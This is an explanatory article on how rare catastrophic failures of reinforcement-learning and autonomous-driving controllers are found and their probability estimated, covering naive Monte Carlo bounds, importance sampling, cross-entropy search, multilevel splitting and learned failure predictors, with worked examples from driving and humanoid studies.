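# Rare catastrophic failures in reinforcement learning controllers: how they are found and how their probability is estimated

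## Why ordinary training and testing miss rare failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers use the method to train controllers for cars, walking robots and other machines. A controller here is the trained program (researchers usually say "policy") that maps sensor readings to the machine's next action. Some controllers do well in nearly every situation but fail disastrously in a few. Researchers try to find those failures before the machine goes into service and to estimate how often they will happen.

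Most of the terms used here can be explained with a simulated racing car. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 study from the AI company DeepMind, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained controllers to drive in a simulator named TORCS. At each step, the controller receives 15 numbers that describe the car's position, its velocity and the nearby shape of the track. It earns reward for speed along the centre of the track and receives a large penalty for hitting a wall, which ends the run. Each run is called an episode, and its starting conditions and surroundings are called the scenario. Here the scenario is the shape of the track, which changes from episode to episode. For a walking robot it might be a starting pose, and for a car in traffic it might be the behaviour of the other cars.

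A random generator supplies the tracks, and it draws some shapes more often than others. Its probabilities form the base distribution, the model of how often each scenario occurs in normal operation. The failure probability, p, is the chance that an episode drawn from the base distribution ends in failure, which here means a collision with a wall. Written out, p is a sum over all scenarios x:

p = Σ P(failure | x) · P(x)

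*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* gives the same formula for real cars, where x represents the variables of the driving environment at their natural frequencies. Because p is an average, it can be small even if the controller crashes half the time on some tracks. If the generator draws such tracks once in 2,000 episodes, they add only 1/4,000 to p.

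Uesato and colleagues evaluated five driving controllers. The median one crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, the worst once in 200 and the best once in 2,700. Each had trained for roughly 270,000 episodes on a harder mix of tracks with sharper turns. Training on this mix had already cut the failure rate about twentyfold.

### Rare failures and unfamiliar inputs

A crash on an awkward but legitimate track is a rare failure because the generator can draw that track but seldom does. If the simulator never produces ice, icy scenarios have probability zero under the base distribution and add nothing to p, however badly the controller handles them.

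Much of the work on "adversarial examples", inputs altered to fool a neural network, concerns inputs unlike those the network trained on. Uesato and colleagues instead tested controllers only on scenarios from the training distribution. Failures in these scenarios are arguably more worrying, since they can't be blamed on using the controller outside its intended conditions. This restriction also means that p is only as reliable as the base distribution used to define it.

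### What a tester can learn by counting

The obvious test is to draw scenarios from the base distribution, run the controller in each, and divide the number of failures by the number of episodes. This is called naive Monte Carlo. "Monte Carlo" means estimating a quantity by random sampling, and "naive" means that the sampling does not favour dangerous scenarios. The estimate is correct on average whatever the failure probability p, but the number of episodes it requires is a problem.

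If episodes are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. Suppose a tester has run n episodes and seen no failure. She can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p so large that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound is

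p ≈ 3/n

Drug-safety specialists know this as the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, a drug may still have a side effect that no one in the trial experienced. The figure 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. It also applies only to the controller that was tested. Retraining changes p, so strictly the count of test runs has to start again.

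A test of a commercial product shows how little a run without failures can establish. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck's planning software in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. (The planner follows a hierarchy of rules and was not trained by reinforcement learning, but the same statistics apply.) They ran 2,000 naive Monte Carlo episodes, which took 26 hours, and saw no collision. Two algorithms that search for dangerous noise patterns, once trained, each produced collisions within 300 episodes. By the rule of three, 2,000 collision-free episodes show only that the collision probability p is below about 1 in 670, and it may be much lower.

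As controllers improve, it takes more test episodes to observe a failure. Uesato and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand, and their median controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. One would expect 2.7 falls in 300,000 episodes, but the chance of seeing none is (1 − 1/110,000)^300,000, or about 6.5%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 episodes, more than the roughly 275,000 used for training. A more ordinary test of 10,000 episodes would show no falls 91% of the time, and the team would probably conclude that the robot does not fall.

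Seeing one failure is still a long way from measuring p. For that the useful yardstick is the relative error, the error of the estimate divided by the true value. An error of 0.0001 is trivial if p is one half and hopeless if p is 0.00001. Each episode yields a 1 (failure) or a 0, with variance p(1 − p), so the average of n episodes has variance p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance, (1 − p)/(pn), the form in which *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) states it for faults in communication networks. The typical relative error e is the square root of that, and solving for n gives

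n ≈ 1/(p e²)

For a relative error of e, the tester has to collect about 1/e² failures, which is 100 for an error of 10%. For the humanoid, this takes 11 million episodes, about forty times the length of training.

| Failure probability | Failure-free run needed for a 95% bound at that level | Run needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 episodes (simulated driving) | 3,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes |
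| 1 in 110,000 episodes (simulated humanoid) | 330,000 episodes | 11 million episodes |
| 1 in 100 million miles (a road car) | 300 million miles | 10 billion miles |

The last row comes from a thought experiment by Uesato and colleagues. Suppose a manufacturer decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it fails less than once in 100 million miles, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile. Uesato and colleagues say that the manufacturer would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident of this. Even that distance is too short for high confidence, because a car that fails at exactly this rate would have a 37% chance of completing it without an accident. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without a failure.

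In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock reach a similar conclusion from real accident statistics. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The difficulty comes from how rare deaths are, since injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one would be sufficient. Kalra and Paddock also point out that safety becomes harder to assess as the cars become safer.

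Simulated tests run faster than road tests, but estimating the probability of a rare failure takes just as many of them if scenarios are drawn at their natural frequency. Other sampling methods can reduce that number. Importance sampling, for example, draws dangerous scenarios more often than they naturally occur, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

### Why training meets the same shortage

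Training, like testing, depends on random sampling, so it may not remove the rare failures that testing misses. The controller is a neural network with many adjustable parameters. In each round, the training algorithm takes a batch of episodes and estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise expected reward. This estimate is an average over the episodes in that batch. If almost none of them involve danger, the estimate contains very little information about it.

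Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, state this as a theorem. They divide the data into a large ordinary part, which contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and a small critical part, a fraction r of the data, which carries all the information. They compare a gradient estimate that averages over all the data with one that sets the ordinary data's contribution to zero. Both estimates are right on average, but under an assumption discussed below, the variance of the first is at least 1/r times that of the second.

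A toy case with a single parameter shows where the factor comes from. Each critical episode pushes the parameter up by g, and each ordinary episode pushes it up or down by g with equal chance, so the ordinary pushes average out to zero. The true gradient is then r·g, where r is the fraction of episodes that are critical. With all the data included, the variance per episode is about g², nearly all of it noise from ordinary driving. Setting the ordinary pushes to zero reduces the variance to about r·g², which is smaller by a factor of 1/r. If one episode in a million is critical, the estimate from all the data has a million times the variance of the estimate from critical episodes alone.

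In the toy case, reducing the relative error of the gradient to e takes about 1/(r²e²) episodes with the full estimate and about 1/(r e²) with the filtered one. The second figure is the naive Monte Carlo formula with r in place of p. The filtered estimate still needs many episodes when r is small, because discarding ordinary episodes removes their noise but does not produce more dangerous ones.

The factor of 1/r assumes that the squared size of an episode's contribution to the gradient does not depend on whether the episode is critical. Formally, E[X²·1_B] = E[X²]·E[1_B], where X is the contribution and 1_B equals 1 for data in the critical set B and 0 otherwise. The toy case satisfies this because every push has size g. Liu and Feng argue that real networks come close to it at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. The assumption is more doubtful later, because a controller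 that has mastered ordinary driving may get only small pushes from ordinary episodes, and including them then adds less variance. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng's version in *Nature Communications*, adds that the variance can still rise dramatically with rarity when the ordinary data's contribution is merely close to zero. (It describes the growth as exponential because it measures rarity on a logarithmic scale, but the factor is the same 1/r.) The theorem is best taken as an account of the mechanism, not a measurement of how much noise any particular driving controller suffered.

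Liu and Feng warn against equating the critical data with crashes. To improve, the training algorithm has to compare actions that led to a crash with actions that avoided one. Crashes supply only the penalties, so the algorithm also needs near-misses, in which the car met the same kind of danger and escaped. Without them, the gradient is wrong. Not all of a crash episode is critical either. The quiet minutes before another driver swerves may contain no useful information. A developer who wants to train on the critical data must therefore first identify them, and Liu and Feng leave that problem open.

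As a controller improves during training, failures become even scarcer. At its final failure rate, the humanoid controller would have fallen only two or three times in a training run of 275,000 episodes. Most of the falls it learned from came earlier, when it performed worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a related hazard for systems that train a separate network to predict danger.

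The paper attributes this to the controller's improvement. As the controller improves, unsafe events become rarer in the training data, and the predictor can forget kinds of failure it had learned to recognise. The paper's remedy is to store unsafe episodes in a separate memory and mix a fixed share of them into every batch. This keeps past failures in the training data but cannot add failures that never occurred during training.

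The failure rate need not fall steadily during training. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a humanoid controller from successive points in training and ran 160,000 episodes with each. Robustness rose and fell between versions, and picking the final one would not have given a robust controller. They consider this consistent with a training process that rarely encounters the failures it should remove. Part of the variation must be chance. A version that falls once in 50,000 episodes would fall only about three times in 160,000 on average, which is too few to rank the better versions reliably, even though the test used 231 days of processor time.

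## Estimating accident probability by importance sampling

Testers who control the simulator can use importance sampling because they also control which scenarios it draws. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the technique as common in studies of automated driving.

To oversample dangerous scenarios, she replaces the base distribution P with an altered one, the proposal distribution Q. Each scenario x then gets an importance weight, its probability under P divided by its probability under Q:

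w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

A scenario that Q draws 100 times too often has a weight of 1/100. Let Fᵢ be 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n episodes is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · Fᵢ

To see that this is correct on average, take the expected value of one term under Q:

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · P(failure | x) = Σ P(x) · P(failure | x) = p

Q cancels in the expectation, so any proposal distribution gives an unbiased estimate of p, provided that Q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur. The choice of Q affects only how widely the estimates scatter around p.

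### A worked example

Suppose 1 scenario in 10,000 is hard, and the controller fails in 10% of hard scenarios and never in the others. The failure probability is then p = 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. Naive Monte Carlo needs 1/(p e²) = 10 million episodes for a relative error of e = 10%, and only about 1,000 of them involve a hard scenario.

If Q now draws hard scenarios half the time, the weight of a hard scenario is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. An episode fails with probability 0.05 and then contributes 0.0002 to the sum; otherwise it contributes nothing. The mean is 0.05 × 0.0002 = 10⁻⁵, which equals p. The variance is 0.05 × 0.0002² − (10⁻⁵)² = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, and dividing by p² gives a relative variance of 19 per episode. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 19/0.01 = 1,900 episodes, about 5,000 times fewer than before.

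The example favors importance sampling because the tester knows in advance which scenarios are hard. If she trusted that knowledge completely, she could draw only hard scenarios and finish in 900 episodes, but she would miss any failure in an easy one. Under the half-and-half proposal, a failure in an easy scenario would have a weight of about 2, as much as 10,000 failures in hard scenarios combined. A single easy-scenario failure among the 1,900 episodes would raise the estimate a hundredfold.

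### Learning a proposal distribution

The ideal proposal distribution draws only scenarios that end in failure, in proportion to their natural probability. If the scenario fully determines the outcome, this distribution is P(x)/p on the failing scenarios and zero elsewhere. Every weight then equals p, so one episode gives p exactly. But O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can use this distribution directly, because writing it down requires the unknown p.

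They approximate it with the cross-entropy method. The method needs a graded measure of danger, f(x), since outright failures are at first too rare to learn from. Low values of f mean danger, and an episode counts as a failure if f falls to a threshold γ or below. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal distribution and run the controller in each.
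2. Keep the most dangerous share of the episodes, say 1%. The highest f among them becomes a temporary threshold.
3. Weight each kept episode by P(x)/Q(x), using the current Q.
4. Refit the proposal distribution to the weighted episodes.
5. Repeat. Each batch should be more dangerous than the last, so the temporary threshold falls until it reaches γ.

The tester then fixes the proposal distribution and draws a fresh batch for the estimate. Without the weights in step 3, the refit would copy the distortion already present in the distribution each batch is drawn from. The refit is meant to find the member Q of the family closest to the ideal distribution P*, which means minimising −Σ P*(x) ln Q(x), the cross-entropy that gives the method its name.

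A one-dimensional example shows how quickly the method can work. Let x measure how abruptly another driver brakes, with a standard normal distribution, and suppose the car crashes whenever x exceeds 4. That happens about once in 32,000 episodes, so a first batch of 5,000 will probably contain no crash. The most extreme 1% of the batch lies above 2.33 and averages about 2.67, so the refit moves the proposal's mean to about 2.67. About 9% of episodes in the next batch then end in a crash. The weighted average of x over those crashes is about 4.23, and a proposal centred on that value produces a crash in 59% of episodes.

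### The Interstate 80 experiment

O'Kelly and colleagues tested complete driving systems in a simulator. The car under test shared a stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, about 2 km long, with five other cars driven by neural networks. The researchers trained these networks on traffic recordings published by the US Department of Transportation, using generative adversarial imitation learning. In this method, one network generates driving behaviour while a second learns to distinguish it from the recordings, and the first earns reward when the second classifies its behaviour as recorded driving.

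Human drivers vary, so the researchers trained several such networks and fitted a normal distribution to their parameters. Each scenario draws 404 network parameters from this distribution, along with the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds. O'Kelly and colleagues put the total at about 500 dimensions.

They measure danger by time-to-collision, the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, and f is its minimum over the episode. They measure the distance from the centre of the car under test, so f stays above zero even in a crash, and sideswipes score lower than front or rear collisions. Their sample videos include one crash and one near miss with the same minimum, 0.23 seconds. They therefore estimate the probability that time-to-collision falls below a threshold, which is not quite the probability of a crash.

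One of the two controllers tested relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The other steered by camera images and used lidar for the throttle. Both had learned by imitating human drivers, not by reinforcement learning. The method also applies to controllers trained by reinforcement learning because it uses only the value of f from each episode, not the controller's network or training history. Such a controller would have its own p and need its own proposal distribution, but the calculation would be the same.

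Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, tested importance sampling on a controller they had trained by deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to cross a small grid containing lava. The controller failed about 4 times in 1,000. Their version of importance sampling alters the environment's behaviour at every step of an episode. Its estimate stabilised after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for naive Monte Carlo.

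### Counting the cost of the search

The table gives O'Kelly and colleagues' estimates per million episodes, with standard errors. (The caption on their results for the vision controller names the other controller, but the text makes clear which one they tested.) The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the standard error naive Monte Carlo would have had if it had also run as many extra episodes as were used to learn the proposal distribution.

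| Controller and threshold | Importance sampling | Naive, same number of evaluation episodes | Naive, 1.3 million episodes | Naive standard error with search episodes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Lidar, 0.15 s | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 | 81 ± 8 | 12 |
| Lidar, 0.19 s | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,330 ± 32 | 47 |
| Lidar, 0.20 s | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,860 ± 38 | 56 |
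| Vision, 0.22 s | 59 ± 18 | 113 ± 46 | – | 39 |
| Vision, 0.23 s | 130 ± 29 | 206 ± 62 | – | 53 |
| Vision, 0.24 s | 190 ± 31 | 432 ± 90 | – | 76 |
| Vision, 0.25 s | 452 ± 135 | 675 ± 113 | – | 96 |

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly and colleagues claim that their method speeds up evaluation by 2 to 20 times over naive Monte Carlo. They base this claim on how many more dangerous events the learned proposal distribution produces per evaluation episode, and leave out the episodes spent learning that distribution. The submitted version claimed a smaller speed-up, which two of the published NeurIPS reviews give as 1.5 to 5 times.

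Counting the search episodes reverses the result for the lidar controller. The search used 500,000 episodes (100 rounds of 5,000), and the evaluation used another 100,000. With the same total of 600,000 episodes, naive Monte Carlo would have been more precise than importance sampling at every threshold in the table, with a standard error about half as large at the rarest one.

The method was tuned on this controller. The search only has to be run once, so a tester who kept sampling would eventually save more effort than the search took. On these figures, however, she would need roughly 900,000 evaluation episodes to break even at the 0.14-second threshold.

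The vision controller's search used far fewer episodes, with 20 rounds of 1,000, followed by 50,000 for evaluation. Even counting the search episodes, importance sampling was more precise at the three rarest thresholds, where naive Monte Carlo with all 70,000 episodes would have had about twice the standard error. Naive Monte Carlo would have needed between 3 and 6 times as many episodes to match it. That factor falls to between 2 and 3 if the importance sampling estimates are right, because the naive standard errors in the table are based on higher estimates of p. At 0.25 seconds, naive Monte Carlo was more precise even without the extra 20,000 episodes.

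The importance sampling estimates may also be too low. For the vision controller, all four are below the naive estimates, by about 2.5 combined standard errors at the 0.24-second threshold, and there is no long naive run to show which are right. For the lidar controller, there is a long naive run, and three of the four estimates fall below it. The estimates at different thresholds share episodes, so they are not independent evidence, but unstable importance weights do tend to produce underestimates.

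### Why many dimensions make the weights unstable

If the coordinates of a scenario are independent, its importance weight is a product with one ratio for each coordinate, so small distortions multiply. Suppose a coordinate has a standard normal distribution and no effect on failure, and the proposal distribution shifts its mean by δ. The estimate stays unbiased, but the mean square of its terms grows by a factor of e^(δ²). With 400 such coordinates the factor is e^(400δ²), which is about 55 for shifts of 0.1 standard deviations and nearly 9 million for shifts of 0.2.

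In practice, the tester sees many tiny weights and, very rarely, an enormous one. Most tests include none of the enormous weights, so their estimates are too low. The standard error is computed from the same sample, so it is usually too low as well.

O'Kelly and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the proposal distribution close to the base distribution. They let the search shift the mean of each of the 404 network parameters by at most 0.01, kept the parameters' spread fixed, and limited how far the starting conditions could change. These limits also kept the other drivers' behavior reasonably human. They probably explain part of the modest gain, since a proposal distribution so close to the base distribution can't make failures very common. Within the limits, the search found a distribution in which other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues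 left methods that scale better with dimension to future work.

Without such care, the cross-entropy method can fail badly. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) tested it on five simulated problems with 40 to 202 dimensions and failure probabilities near 1 in 1,000. When the proposal distribution was an ordinary mixture of Gaussians, the method underestimated the failure probability by more than 99% on all five.

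One difficulty is the number of parameters to fit. In 200 dimensions, each Gaussian's covariance matrix has 20,100 distinct entries, and the mixture had eight Gaussians, but each refit used only about 2,000 samples. Kruse and colleagues therefore let each Gaussian stretch freely in only eight directions, which brought the average error below 3% on four of the five problems. On the fifth, an F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system with drifting sensors, the estimate was still about half the true value.

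Repeated tests can give similar estimates that are all wrong. Xu and colleagues ran a simplified cross-entropy method on a simulated left turn that ends in a crash 6% of the time. It estimated the crash probability as close to zero, with almost no variation between runs. They suspect that it had concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

Another approach is to locate the dangerous region first. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to separate dangerous scenarios from safe ones, find the most probable points in the dangerous region and centre a Gaussian on each (*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*). They report needing 43 times fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo for a 10% relative error, and over 600 times fewer for a traffic-sign classifier. The method assumes a Gaussian base distribution. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event methods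 more generally for commonly relying on simplified random models or coarse variables, which can make the simulated traffic less realistic.

### OpenPilot and multilevel splitting

Two of O'Kelly's co-workers and O'Kelly himself took a different route a year later. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, evaluated OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from the company Comma AI that combines neural networks for perception with a conventional planner. They searched for failures by multilevel splitting, which avoids importance weights by writing a small probability as a product of larger ones:

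P(f < γ) = P(f < L₁) · P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) · … · P(f < γ | f < Lₖ)

The algorithm estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each, for example, give 1 in 10,000. The algorithm starts with a batch of scenarios from the base distribution, discards the safest, and replaces them with copies of the others. It then alters the copies at random in a way that is consistent with the base distribution and keeps them at least as dangerous as the current threshold. In theory, the relative variance of the estimate grows with ln(1/p), where p is the accident probability, whereas for naive Monte Carlo it grows with 1/p.

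Norden and colleagues then fitted a flexible neural-network model to the failures they had found and used it as the proposal distribution for importance sampling. When they compared this with naive Monte Carlo, they allowed the latter as many extra episodes as the splitting stage had used. The variance of their estimate was still about 100 times lower for events with a time-to-collision under 1 second.

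An episode counted as a failure if time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the failures include some very near misses. OpenPilot failed about once in 10,000 ten-second episodes, or once in 1,250 miles. Most failures involved heavy rain or direct sunlight on the camera. In one crash, the vision system correctly reported great uncertainty about the car ahead, but the planner made poor use of that information and accelerated into the car. The simulation had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, and left out the system that monitors the driver's attention. The estimated failure rate is therefore not a crash rate for OpenPilot on the road.

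### Training the traffic

The largest measured savings come from Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They reduce the dimension problem by leaving most of the traffic alone. Let u(k) be the manoeuvres of the other vehicles at time step k, and s(k) the positions and speeds of all vehicles. The importance weight of an episode is a product over time steps:

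W = Π P(u(k) | s(k)) / Q(u(k) | s(k))

The likelihood ratio is 1 and adds no variance wherever the other vehicles behave naturally. Feng and colleagues therefore alter behaviour only at critical moments, and only for the vehicle that poses the greatest danger at that moment.

Here, reinforcement learning trains the traffic, while the car under test stays fixed. A neural network sets the probability that the chosen vehicle makes an adversarial manoeuvre. An episode without a crash receives zero reward. A crash receives a penalty equal to the product of two importance weights, one for the proposal distribution being trained and one for the distribution that generates the training episodes. The average penalty equals the mean square of the estimator's terms, so maximising reward minimises the variance of the estimate. Training skips the steps at which nothing critical is happening, which made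 up 99.8% of all steps in the basic experiment. The method is called "dense" because it skips these steps, and the skipping relies on the same variance argument as Liu and Feng's theorem.

In an alternative version, the network being trained also generated its own training episodes. Crashes became more frequent, but the estimated crash rate was too low. If such a network fails to select a manoeuvre that leads to a crash, that crash disappears from its training data, and the network isn't penalised for the omission. Feng and colleagues avoided this by generating the training episodes from a fixed distribution, in which the chosen vehicle makes its adversarial manoeuvre with 1% probability.

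In the basic experiment, a car drives 400 metres on a two-lane highway and crashes about once in 6 million episodes. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million naive episodes but only 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million naive episodes, so the comparison does not depend on extrapolation. Across seven highway settings, the trained traffic reduced the number of episodes needed by a factor of 940 to 2,300.

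They also report savings of around 100,000 times for a real car driving among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, which needed only 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. These savings are not comparable with the simulation results because they simplified the traffic models to keep the number of tests manageable. The test counts exclude training, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the same trained traffic worked on a second car model without retraining, again with a saving of about 1,000 times, so a tester can use one training run for several cars.

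Several of the same researchers have since proposed a safety test for outside assessors that uses the method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which treats the car as a black box and applies importance sampling to the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles. The companion paper, *Part II* (2026), applies the procedure to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test facility. With ordinary traffic, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's accident records.

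Autoware.Universe crashed at an estimated rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed previously unknown faults, such as unexpected stops in certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed. Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a system that crashes this often. At one crash every 330 miles, naive simulation would need about 33,000 miles to collect the 100 crashes required for a 10% relative error. It would need about 33 million miles for a car that crashed as rarely as human drivers do.

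## Searching for scenarios in which a controller fails

The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting both need a graded measure of danger, such as time-to-collision. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no outcome, because their humanoid either fell or stayed up. They trained a neural network to predict, from the scenario alone, how likely the controller is to fail. They used this failure predictor, which they call an AVF, both to find failures and to estimate p.

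The predictor outputs a probability because the same scenario can lead to different outcomes. A robot that starts from a given pose may fall in one episode and stay up in the next, because the simulator and the controller are also random. If a tester knew the true failure probability f(x) of every scenario x, she could find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the scenario with the highest f(x). In practice she has to learn f from data, and the finished controller fails too rarely to supply enough examples.

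### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato and colleagues used data from training, because earlier versions of the controller fail much more often and training has already run those episodes. Each record contains the scenario, the outcome, the stage of training and, for the humanoid, the amount of random noise the training algorithm added to the actions. They dropped the earliest records, from when the controller failed very frequently, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

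A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose that the failure probability is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where θ is the version of the controller, g(x) is the difficulty of the scenario and h(θ) is the weakness of that version. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the final version. But h multiplies every scenario's prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of scenarios stays the same.

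The search rule is simple:

1. Draw n scenarios from the base distribution.
2. Run the controller only in the one with the highest predicted failure probability.
3. Repeat with fresh scenarios until the controller fails.

The researchers set n to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. A prediction takes almost no computation compared with a simulated episode. Drawing new scenarios each time is less risky than searching for the single scenario with the highest prediction anywhere, because that scenario might score highest only through an error in the predictor, and running it repeatedly would then achieve nothing.

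They tested five controllers on each task. For the median driving controller, the search took 5 episodes on average to find a first crash, compared with 1,000 for naive Monte Carlo. For the median humanoid controller, it took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for naive Monte Carlo. The result does not depend on a careful choice of n, since with pools a tenth of the size the median search still needed only 23 episodes for driving and 173 for the humanoid.

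A simpler method is to re-run the scenarios in which the controller failed during training, starting with the most recent. On the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, which is fewer than random testing needed but roughly 300 times as many as the predictor needed. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid controllers, which had learned to handle all of those scenarios but still fell in others.

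### Using the predictor to estimate risk

The predictor can also supply the proposal distribution for importance sampling. The obvious choice is to draw scenarios in proportion to P(x) · f(x), but Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate has the lowest variance when

Q(x) ∝ P(x) · √f(x)

The variance depends on the mean square of the estimator's terms, Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x), which this choice of Q minimises.

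If a controller fails 4% of the time in one scenario and 1% of the time in another that is equally common, the square roots of these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, so the tester should draw the scenarios 2 to 1. The mean square is then 0.0225, compared with 0.025 for naive Monte Carlo. Drawing them 4 to 1, in proportion to their failure probabilities, gives 0.025 again, because the safer scenario is drawn so seldom that each of its failures has a weight of 2.5, four times the weight of the other scenario's failures. Even the best ratio reduces the mean square by only a tenth here because the two failure probabilities are so similar, but the reduction becomes large when f varies by orders of magnitude.

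To sample from Q, the tester draws a scenario x from the base distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x); otherwise she draws again. She runs the controller only in the scenarios she keeps. To estimate the failure probability, she weights each failure by 1/√f(x), averages over all the episodes she ran, and multiplies the result by the mean of √f over a large batch of scenarios drawn from the base distribution. She can compute that mean without running any episodes.

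The researchers first measured the failure probability p by naive Monte Carlo, using 5 million episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They then counted how many episodes each estimator needed for its estimate to fall between p/3 and 3p in 95% of repeated trials. For driving, the predictor-based estimator needed 750 episodes and naive Monte Carlo needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the predictor-based estimator needed 15,000 and naive Monte Carlo needed 510,000, which is nearly twice the length of training. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for search, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to account for all of them. The accuracy target is also loose, since an estimate of 1 in 40,000 counts as a success when the true rate is 1 in 110,000.

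This rough estimate is still good enough for choosing between controllers, such as the 50 versions of the humanoid controller, whose robustness rose and fell during training. Naive Monte Carlo found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions, so it could not distinguish between them. The predictor-based estimator soon identified the weak versions, and the version it selected was over three times as robust as the one chosen using naive Monte Carlo.

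### Whether weak and strong controllers fail alike

The method assumes that weaker versions of the controller fail in ways related to how the final version fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the two sets of failures look nothing alike. If a new kind of failure appeared late in training, the predictor would probably rate the scenarios that cause it as safe, so the search would skip them and the estimator would seldom sample them.

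They reply that their estimator must cover the failures well. If it badly undersampled some kind of failure, the few examples it did draw would have enormous importance weights, and the estimates would vary widely. Instead, the estimates settled near the true value. This is good evidence for the two tasks studied, where millions of naive episodes had already established that value. Without it, a tester could miss a failure mode and wrongly conclude that p is low.

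The researchers also say the design offers some protection. A predictor trained on weaker controllers usually overestimates the risk of failure. The humanoid predictor compares each scenario with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training data, and gives a higher failure probability when even those are far away. A tester can also run naive Monte Carlo alongside and use its estimate whenever it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

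Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *DreamTest*. They re-ran scenarios from the training logs of three controllers, which parked a car, balanced a humanoid and drove around a track, using the final version of each controller. The final controllers passed about 60% of the recorded parking and humanoid failures and 38% of the driving failures (calculated from the paper's counts). The final humanoid controller fell in about 41% of the scenarios where it had failed during training, but in only 4% of those where it had passed. This supports a weak form of the assumption, that past failure makes present failure more likely but not certain. However, these controllers fail in 1.4% to 12.8% of scenarios, and the relationship may differ for a controller that fails once in 110,000.

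In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) keep the predictor but change the search. They start from a scenario and alter the features that most affect its predicted failure probability. Their tool, Indago, found 50% more failures than the sampling rule of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were more varied. Some of the extra failures may repeat known ones, because Indago's recommended search starts from failures already in the training log.

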